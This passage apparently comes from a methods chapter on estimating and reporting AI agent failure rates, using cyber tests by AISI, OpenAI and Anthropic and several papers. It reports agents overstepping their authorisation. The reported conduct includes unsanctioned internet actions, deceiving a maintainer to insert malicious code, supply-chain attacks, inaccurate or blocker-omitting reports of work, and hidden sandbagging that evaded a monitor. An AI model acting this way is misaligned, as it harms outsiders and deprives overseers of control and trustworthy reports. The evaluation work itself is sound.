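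In most of these forecasts, the behaviour was one fixed sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. A model could reveal the same information in many other sentences, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and checked each for a key term. The forecast probability for the worst query was off by 17 percentage points on average. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. This test is closer to what a safety tester needs, but sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries requires a million answers.

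Jones and colleagues' method assumes that the queries in the test and in use come from the same source. If attackers learn from each other, or customers find new uses for the model, the worst query may come from a group that the test did not include. The method also fits its line to ten points, and the line fails if the most dangerous queries are so rare that none of their kind is among the ten. The longest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they have not tested this.

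Angell and colleagues made a related forecast using the estimated chance of any harmful answer rather than the chance of a fixed sentence. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and because the split was random, nearly every query had rewordings in both. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model itself to make forecasts of its worst case more accurate.

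### The number of answers until the first unsafe one

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many times someone must send a given prompt to get an unsafe answer from the model. They call this number $T$ the *time to unsafe sampling*. If the answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability $p$, the average of $T$ is $1/p$.

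The average is a poor guide to safe use, because many first failures come much earlier. Davidov and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound $L$ for each prompt, such that $T$ is at least $L$ for 90% of prompts. If a prompt's failure rate were known to be 1 in 1,000, the first failure would come after 1,000 answers on average, but the bound would be 106, since $0.999^{105} \approx 0.90$.

In practice the rate is unknown, and sampling every new prompt thousands of times would cost too much. The method predicts the bound from the text of the prompt:

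1. The researchers sample 500 answers to each prompt in a training set and fit a model that predicts how early the first unsafe answer will come.
2. They take a separate set of prompts, sample answers up to a limit fixed in advance for each one, and estimate how often the predicted bound was too high. Prompts that reach the limit without an unsafe answer are censored runs.
3. They adjust the bounds so that the estimated share of prompts with too high a bound is no more than 10%.

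To save money, the second step samples answers for only a random subset of prompts. Each chosen prompt that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but it is weaker than the 90% target suggests. The published theorem subtracts a margin from that target, which depends on the number of prompts in the second step and the largest weight a prompt can have. With about 20,000 prompts, as in the main experiment, and 95% confidence, the guaranteed share is about 87% if every prompt has a weight of 1, but only about 72% if weights can reach 10.

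The experiment used 99,442 half-sentences from a collection designed to provoke toxic language. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, generated about 30 million completions, and an automatic classifier marked the toxic ones. The bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every sampling budget. A simpler way of distributing the samples gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The 90% is an average over all prompts. For example, the bounds could hold for only 70% of a risky fifth of the prompts and 95% of the rest. Davidov and colleagues warn that a company can no longer rely on the 90% if it exempts the prompts with the highest bounds from monitoring. The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same source as the old ones, and "unsafe" means whatever the classifier flags.

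### Test prompts and real prompts

Researchers can estimate very small probabilities with few runs if they can choose the prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They find prompts that lead to fairly long answers, search near them for prompts that lead to longer ones, and multiply together the shares that pass each stage. If 10% pass at each of three stages, the estimated probability is 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 answers from a model.

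But their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and the estimates varied substantially with how the strings were generated. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), starts instead from real past conversations with identifying details removed. The developer has the new model write the next reply and checks it for misbehaviour. The developer can publish the expected failure rates before release and compare them with the rates users then encounter. None of the other methods in this section has been checked this way.

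The simulation is hardest when the model uses tools, because the developer may have to reconstruct files and websites as they were at the time. It also cannot include uses that begin only once the new model is available. Since it samples ordinary conversations directly, the rule of three applies, so 100,000 simulated replies without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 100,000.

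## The UK AI Security Institute's agent tests: counting and sorting failures

An agent that works for hours can take several forbidden actions in one run, so a tester must decide whether to count runs or actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, faced this decision after a test in July 2026.

### Nineteen actions or ten runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to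 get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) introduces the test with the count of 19 actions. That count has no natural denominator, because a run can contain any number of actions. It also depends on how finely the labeller divides the agent's behaviour. According to OpenAI (2026), the first of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions included using another agent's access token, trying to get around account limits and registering accounts with outside providers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that there were six providers. Counting each registration separately would turn the two actions into at least eight. AISI warns that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents"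 and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity.

Counting runs gives 10 of 122, or 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. The number of actions helps an investigator who has to trace and undo them, but only the share of runs estimates how often another run would go wrong. A larger unit can make the result sound even worse. In a post of 21 July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The unit there is the evaluation, so the statement would be true if each evaluation had just one run with cheating.

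### The number of runs behind each model

Mythos 5's 17 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2 would be compatible with the models being equally safe if Mythos 5 had done far more runs. AISI reports 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and states that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run. Readers can work out the remaining figures by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Wilson 95% interval |
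|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

None of these models failed at the overall rate of 8%. If AISI had run the other five models ten times as often and still seen no failures, the overall rate would have been 1.9%.

Fisher's exact test comparing 9 of 43 with 1 of 35 gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the runs weren't independent, because the agents shared the real internet. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol's access token came from another company's agent. Some of the ten failures may therefore have happened only because of earlier ones, which makes the intervals too narrow and the p-value too low.

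The runs also differed in their instructions. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI also saw agents go beyond the task in some runs that had the necessary instructions, so the fault doesn't explain every case. A fair comparison would still report each model's failure rate separately for faulty and correct prompts, in case one model received more faulty prompts.

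### Replays and interrupted runs

Anthropic later replayed the Mythos 5 incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is the chance of an attack once a run has reached that point. If only 1 run in 40 reached it, the rate per full run would be about 2%. Replays are useful for comparing models in an identical situation, but the other three models had to continue a history that Mythos 5 had created and might never have reached on their own.

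A smaller question is whether to count interrupted runs in the denominator. In an AISI capability test on a hardened simulated network, two models succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further GPT-6 Astra run cut short by an unrelated infrastructure problem. Reporting the counts this way is better because readers can see that one run is missing and why, and can work out that the worst case is 11 of 12.

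### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September 2026, AISI published results from a test of whether a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. In full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off and no request for such an attack, GPT-6 Astra completed one against out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. These conditions belong in the same sentence as the numbers, because a reader who sees only "29.2%" may think the model attacked real projects or that the public version would behave this way.

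The figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which gives percentages but not numbers of runs. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the percentages is 48, with 14 failures for GPT-6 Astra and 3 for the other model. GPT-6 Astra's interval would then be 18% to 43%. With 480 runs, it would be 25% to 33%.

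The headline figure of 29.2% appears to come from tests run before AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the agent explicitly to the listed local systems, so it is not the rate at which GPT-6 Astra disobeyed that limit. After the rewrite, the model still attacked "occasionally".

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The older models never asked. An attack that follows an ambiguous reply should be counted as a separate failure mode, because a clear "no" might prevent it. The main limitation AISI names is simulation awareness, meaning that the model may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result.

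OpenAI's figures rank the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's launch claim that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Both results can be right if the scenarios lead the models to overstep in different ways. Reports that use a phrase such as "exceeds its authorised scope" therefore need to describe the scenarios. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a statement to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

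### Building a failure-mode table

A failure-mode table lets a developer see what to fix because it sorts failures, whereas PropensityBench's archetypes sort models into types. Here are the entries for one mode from the July test, with counts that iTnews took from AISI's technical report.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The agent makes attack software on its test machine reachable from the public internet |
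| Trigger | Not established; candidates are a very hard task, a faulty prompt and no rule about internet use |
| Severity | Potential harm to outsiders; no actual harm found |
| Count | 5 runs: 4 by Mythos 5, 1 by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Denominator | 122 runs: 43 by Mythos 5, 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol, 44 by other models |
| Overlap | Allowed; the same run can show other modes |
| Example | GPT-5.6 Sol put a server with attack code online, but the setup did not work |
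| Agreement | To be added: how many people labelled each run and how often they agreed |

For this failure mode alone, the rates are 9.3% for Mythos 5 and 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.37. The evidence that Mythos 5 is worse is much weaker for this mode than for unsanctioned actions as a whole.

The definition has to settle borderline cases. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI counted GPT-5.6 Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network and the task did not require them. A labeller who counted only breaches of an explicit instruction might have found fewer failures.

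Labellers should be careful about taking the trigger from the model's own explanation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which suggests that a mistaken belief triggered the attacks. AISI tested this by editing the summary the model continued from to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall, so the stated belief was probably more of a justification than a cause. The table should call a suspected trigger a candidate until somebody has varied it in this way.

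Reports should record the severity of what the agent attempted separately from the severity of what resulted. In the July test, the worst attempt failed because a human reviewer was alert, so its failure is weak evidence about the model. If a table recorded only the outcome, this attempt would appear no more severe than an unnecessary account registration.

If a run can be counted under more than one failure mode, the counts can add up to more than the number of failed runs, so the table needs to give that number separately. If each run can be counted under only one mode, the tester needs a rule for choosing it.

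### What a table of failures cannot say about rates

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated workplace scenarios. Each scenario came in two conditions, one telling the agent it was trusted to work independently and one warning it to stay within its role. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played a user who pressed the agent for up to four turns, and judged whether the agent had acted unsafely. It labelled 47.1% of the 25,728 runs ("episodes" in the paper) as unsafe. Jia and colleagues then analysed 170 unsafe runs and assigned each a primary cause.

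| Primary cause | Runs | Share of the 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reasoning about its own authority | 48 | 28% |
| Giving in to pressure | 40 | 24% |
| Misreading the context | 29 | 17% |
| Too little thought about consequences | 26 | 15% |
| Other causes | 27 | 16% |

The first four causes cover 143 of the 170 runs, but the categories are hard to separate. In one example, a healthcare assistant finalised a patient's routing without a clinician's confirmation after the user said the queue was backing up. This could count as weak reasoning about authority or as giving in to pressure.

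All 170 runs are failures, so the table doesn't show how often agents fail. If the 170 were a random sample of all unsafe runs, weak reasoning about authority would account for 28% of the 47.1% of runs that were unsafe, or about 13% of all runs. But the sample covers all 12 models and 16 risk categories. If it was balanced to do so, it contains too many failures by safer models for this estimate to hold, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in under 10% of its runs and Llama 3.3 70B in over 80%.

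The table also cannot show that pressure causes failures, since the user applied pressure in the safe runs as well. Comparing the two conditions gives better evidence about causes, because Jia and colleagues assigned the conditions. The warning lowered the unsafe rate for most models and most kinds of risk.

In 93 of the 170 failed runs analysed (54.7%), the first unsafe behaviour came within two turns, which Jia and colleagues describe as before extended interaction. This doesn't show that agents are especially likely to fail early, because runs were limited to four turns. If the risk had been the same at every turn and 47.1% of runs had failed by the fourth, about 58% of the failures would have come in the first two. The share of early failures also depends on the limit, since raising it from four to ten turns in a supplementary test of 180 scenarios increased the unsafe rate from 43.3%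 to 49.4%.

### How often judges agree

Four people checked the judge, GPT-5.4, on 160 runs, with two people labelling each run. The two people agreed on 80.0% of runs, and a person's label matched GPT-5.4's in 78.1% of comparisons. Where the two people agreed, GPT-5.4 gave the same label in 85.2% of runs.

Whether 80% is good depends on how common failures are. *Cohen's kappa* corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

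$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

If two people agree on 80% of runs and each labels half of all runs unsafe, the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each labels only 10% unsafe, the agreement expected by chance is 0.1² + 0.9² = 82%, so 80% is slightly below the level expected by chance.

Judges can also agree on most runs overall but disagree within a category. Llama 4 Maverick, one of three additional judges, labelled about 85% of runs unsafe in two categories, resistance to correction and missing audit trails. GPT-5.4 labelled relatively few runs unsafe in either category. Most pairs of judges still agreed on more than 85% of all runs. Each category makes up a sixteenth of the runs, so even total disagreement in one would lower overall agreement by only about 6 points. Testers should therefore report agreement for each failure mode.

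### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

A judge model can miss real failures and flag safe runs. Its *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe runs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe runs that it passes. With $\pi$ for the true failure rate, the observed rate $q$ combines the failures caught and the false alarms:

$$q = \pi \cdot \text{sens} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{spec}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q+\text{spec}-1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}.$$

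If the judge flags 5% of runs and has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity,

$$\pi = \frac{0.05+0.98-1}{0.80+0.98-1} = \frac{0.03}{0.78} \approx 3.8\%.$$

In 1,000 runs, this would mean about 38 real failures, of which the judge would catch 31. It would also flag 19 of the 962 safe runs, so more than a third of its 50 flags would be false alarms.

A report should give false alarms and misses separately, because an agreement rate alone is not enough for this correction. Suppose that humans had labelled half of the 128 undisputed runs in ForesightSafety-SAGE unsafe. The observed rate of 47.1% would then correspond to a true rate of about 25% if all 19 of GPT-5.4's mismatches were false alarms, and about 67% if all were misses.

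When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. The table keeps the observed rate at 5% and the sensitivity at 80%.

| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 5.1% |
| 98% | 3.8% |
| 96% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 0% |
| 93% | −2.7% |

If the judge passes 98 of 100 safe runs, the Wilson interval for its specificity is 93.0% to 99.4%, and the corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 5.6%. The negative value in the last row is impossible as a failure rate. It occurs because the judge flagged fewer runs than the assumed false-alarm rate alone would produce. The tester should report it as zero, together with the upper end of the interval for the corrected rate.

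This gets worse when failures are rarer. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the same judge would flag 2.08% of runs, compared with 2.00% if the model never failed. Even a tester who knew the judge's specificity exactly would need about 120,000 independent runs for that difference to equal 1.96 standard errors.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure, because there are few known failures to test the judge on. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems. It found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This is encouraging, but with only four incidents, the Wilson interval for sensitivity extends down to 51%. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so the judge might do worse on other kinds of incident.

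A judge's errors distort a condition difference less if the judge is equally accurate in both conditions. The false alarms then cancel out, and the observed difference is the true one multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.78. But if the specificity is 98% in one condition and 96% in the other, a model that never fails will appear to fail 2 percentage points more often in the second.

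For rare failures, having people read the flagged runs is usually better than relying on the formula. In the example with 1,000 runs, they would read the 50 flagged runs and confirm 31 failures. They should also read a random sample of the other 950 to look for misses. If they read 200 and found none, then by the rule of three, at most about 1.5% of the 950, or 14 runs, would be missed failures. The failure rate in the 1,000 runs would then lie between 3.1% and about 4.5%.

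## Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic: comparing a measured rate with a set bar

A failure rate "between 3.1% and 4.5%" is good enough for release only if somebody has set a threshold above it. The largest AI developers set decision thresholds in their safety frameworks. Most of these concern what a model can do rather than how it behaves, but comparing evidence with a threshold raises the same problems in both cases.

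### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model at the Critical level, it must also do this during development, even if it does not plan a release.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition contains a number, so people have to decide how many systems count as "many".

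OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra became firmer over 25 days. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, refers to preliminary evidence that Astra may meet the threshold. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that it does.

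Some of the new evidence came from experts who had Astra attack real software without giving it any ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

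Other evidence was less clear. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone reading "many hardened systems" strictly could have argued either for or against calling the model Critical. If OpenAI was wrong to call it Critical, the main result is unnecessary safeguards and delay. Wrongly deciding that it was not Critical could have harmed people outside the company, which is a good reason to choose Critical in a close case.

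Crossing the threshold did not prevent a release. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, with stronger safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI has since released a second Critical model to paying users, and it gives entering invoices into accounting software as an example of how to use that model.

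### Showing that a model is below a threshold

One working attack can show that a model has a capability. To rule the capability out, a tester needs good reason to believe that neither a better test nor more effort from the model would have revealed it. For this reason, OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound.

For the High level in biology, OpenAI compared Astra with "indicative thresholds" on four tests. Three thresholds are roughly at the level of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the one for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers.

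| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds two thresholds on its plain scores and three if refusals count as correct. OpenAI used the second count because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. It then treated Astra as High as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5 in 2025, when it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. "Treated as High" therefore describes which safeguards apply and does not mean that OpenAI has demonstrated the capability.

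Astra fell short of the Critical level in biology on all four of OpenAI's current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This conclusion depends on Astra having done its best. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. This shows that Astra can hide deliberate poor performance, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects that Astra's successor did hold back, partly because an outside evaluator found large improvements in biology where OpenAI's own tests showed little progress. This is a guess, but a developer who wants to rule out a capability has to address it.

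Small tests make it even harder to rule out a capability. OpenAI placed Astra below the High level in AI self-improvement, based partly on a score of 78% on 41 real debugging problems. The Wilson interval for 32 successes out of 41 is 63% to 88%, so this test alone could not clearly show that the model was below any threshold under 88%. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks later, had reached the High level.

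Anthropic drew similar distinctions in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026. It treats the model as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but judges that it has not reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It also found no sustained twofold speed-up of research. Although that threshold is numerical, measuring a speed-up requires an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without the model. If the estimated speed-up were 1.6 times, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.2, a twofold speed-up would remain possible.

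### A bar at 5%

Suppose a developer will release an agent only if it takes a forbidden action in fewer than 5% of runs. In 100 independent test runs, the agent takes that action 3 times. The observed rate of 3% is below the bar, but the true rate may still be 5% or higher.

The *exact interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is a cautious alternative to Wilson's. Its lower end is the true rate at which 3 or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance:

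$$P(K \ge 3 \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(K \le 3 \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025.$$

With 100 runs, the interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. The bar lies inside it, so the test has not shown whether the agent's true rate is above or below the bar.

| Result | Exact 95% interval | Compared with a bar at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 failures in 100 runs | 6.4% to 20.0% | Above |
| 3 failures in 100 runs | 0.6% to 8.5% | Not settled |
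| 3 failures in 300 runs | 0.2% to 2.9% | Below |

If the agent never fails, the developer needs 59 runs to show a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With one failure, the developer needs 93 runs, with two 124 and with three 153. (These figures use the one-sided bound.)

An agent can fail up to four of 100 runs and still pass if the developer bases the decision on the observed rate, but only one if the developer uses the upper bound. The table gives the chance that an agent passes under each rule.

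| True failure rate | Passes if the observed rate is below 5% | Passes if the 95% upper bound is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 40% |
| 4% | 63% | 9% |
| 6% | 28% | 1.5% |
| 8% | 9% | 0.2% |

If release depends on the observed rate, an agent with a true rate of 6% has a better than one in four chance of release, and the people affected by its actions suffer the consequences of the error. Using the upper bound instead makes an agent with a true rate of 2% more likely to fail than to pass, which mainly hurts the developer and the customers who have to wait for a good product.

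The developer can reduce its own risk under the upper-bound rule by testing more. With 500 runs, the agent with a true rate of 2% would pass about 97% of the time. This is a strong argument for the upper bound, because it gives the party that can afford more runs a reason to pay for them.

A third rule would block the release only if the *lower* bound is above 5%. This gives developers a reason to test as little as possible. An agent that failed in 3 of 20 runs would pass, since even an agent exactly at the bar would fail at least that often about 8% of the time. If the test was small, a sentence such as "we found no significant evidence that the model exceeds the bar" is therefore weak evidence that the model meets it.

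### Safety margins

A test can understate the failure rate in ways that a confidence interval does not cover. For example, the judge model may miss failures, or the agent may behave worse in use than in a test that it recognises. A developer can allow for this by setting a working bar below the real limit.

If the judge catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms, a true failure rate of 5% is measured as 4%, and the developer needs 74 runs without a failure instead of 59. If the developer also allows for the agent failing twice as often in use as in the test, the bar for the measured rate drops to 2% and the number of runs rises to 149. The factor of two is a judgement, but publishing it lets others challenge it.

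OpenAI's decisions on Astra include margins of a different kind. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raises the measured capability, and it acted on "cannot rule out", which puts safeguards in place before the evidence is complete.

### Several tests and one decision

Developers rarely have just one test. These are some of the behavioural results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, including one from AISI.

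| What Astra did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or access error in low-stakes office work | 19% |
| Made an unauthorised transaction in a simulated workplace | 6.8% |
| The same, with OpenAI's default policy on when to ask for approval | 4.3% |
| Attacked outside software in AISI's simulation, with internet use more explicitly ruled out | 0.4% |
| Received a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.06% |
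| Tried to get round a safety monitor's refusal of a command | 0% |

A single 5% bar would make little sense here because it would treat a workaround in low-stakes office work as worse than an attack on other people's software. OpenAI also made several of these tests deliberately difficult, so their rates do not estimate how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use. Each test needs a bar that reflects its difficulty and the harm at stake. The bar also has to specify the test condition, because under a 5% bar for unauthorised transactions, Astra would fail without the approval policy and pass with it.

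The rule for combining tests matters as much as the individual bars. Suppose there are ten independent tests of 100 runs each, and passing a test requires an observed rate below 5%. If a release requires passing all ten, an agent with a true rate of 2% on every test has only a 59% chance of passing. If the developer may choose afterwards which test counts, an agent with a true rate of 8% on every test has a 61% chance of passing at least one.

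Repeated testing has a similar effect. An agent with a true failure rate of 6% has a 28% chance of passing a single test. If the developer responds to each failed test with a small change that doesn't affect the failure rate, the chance of passing within three tests is 62%. Developers should therefore disclose how many versions they tested, or require the final version to pass a larger test.

These calculations assume that the developer set the bar before seeing the results. A bar set afterwards cannot test the result, because it may have been chosen to fit. Someone who sees 3 failures in 100 runs and then proposes a bar of 5% might have proposed 10% after seeing 7 failures.

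OpenAI's biology tests show both the problem and a partial remedy. OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level and set new thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. But it says it was already working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, and it published the results of the old tests one last time. On those tests, Astra scored 0% against a threshold of 30% and 11% against a threshold of 90%, so changing the tests did not alter the conclusion. To rule out hindsight completely, a reader would also need to know when OpenAI fixed each new threshold.

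### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain's other reason was how the model reported its work to users.

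Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* interview, reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to balance persistence with staying within limits, since an agent that works past obstacles may also ignore limits. A bar for overstepping should therefore come with a measure of how much work the agent completes, because an agent that does nothing would otherwise pass.

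None of these reports gives a failure rate, a number of runs or the level of the bar. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which suggests that the company took the results seriously. But they can't tell by how much the model missed the bar, or whether OpenAI compared the bar with the observed rate or with an upper bound.

The lack of numbers became more important on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the reasons for withholding the earlier model but gives no rates for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

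Inaccurate reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may report much more accurately than GPT-6.1 Astra but still less accurately than GPT-6 Astra. Alternatively, OpenAI may have accepted a failure rate in November that it rejected in September. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right if OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra's rate on the same test, along with the bar it used. A bar that required every measure to be at least as good as in the last released Astra model would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra.

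### Expert judgement or a number

Many important thresholds are hard to turn into a rate. A threshold that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" can't be expressed as a percentage, and a benchmark used in its place can stop being informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with another that it recalled. Experts who read the transcripts can notice such problems, and they can also give more weight to one grave failure than to ten trivial ones. Developers may also train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on a test that has a published bar.

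One argument for a set bar is that outsiders can't check a judgement the way they can check a number. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations under the company's framework, consists of OpenAI leaders, and the company loses money when it delays a model. Even honest experts may become more lenient from one release to the next without noticing. A company that fixes a bar in advance can still change its mind, but outsiders can see that it has.

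The objections to numbers are strongest for broad capabilities and weaker for behaviour that a tester can count, such as overstepping a user's authorisation. For such behaviour, a developer could use the number as a minimum requirement. Experts could still hold back a model that passes, as they might after reading one alarming transcript, but they could not release one that fails without publishing the result and their reasons. A faulty test would sometimes delay a model, but the developer could avoid most such delays by checking the test on older models before setting the bar.

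## Reporting standards and a report entry filled in

OpenAI published neither a failure rate nor a threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders could not check its decision to hold the model back. Reporting standards are meant to prevent such gaps by listing the facts testers should publish about every test. Medical researchers, for example, have the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials.

### What STREAM requires

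McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard of this kind for model reports, also called system cards. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 of STREAM has 28 criteria. A report earns half a point on a criterion if it gives the minimum information and a full point if it gives everything. These are the criteria that matter most for thresholds, uncertainty and interpretation:

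| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the testers set them before or after the test |
| Judge model | Whether anyone compared it with human graders or another judge model | A measure of agreement, and whether it covers all answers or a sample |
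| Version and safeguards | Which version the testers used, whether it is the released one, and which safeguards were on | How hard the testers tried to get round the safeguards, and how an unreleased version differs from the released one |
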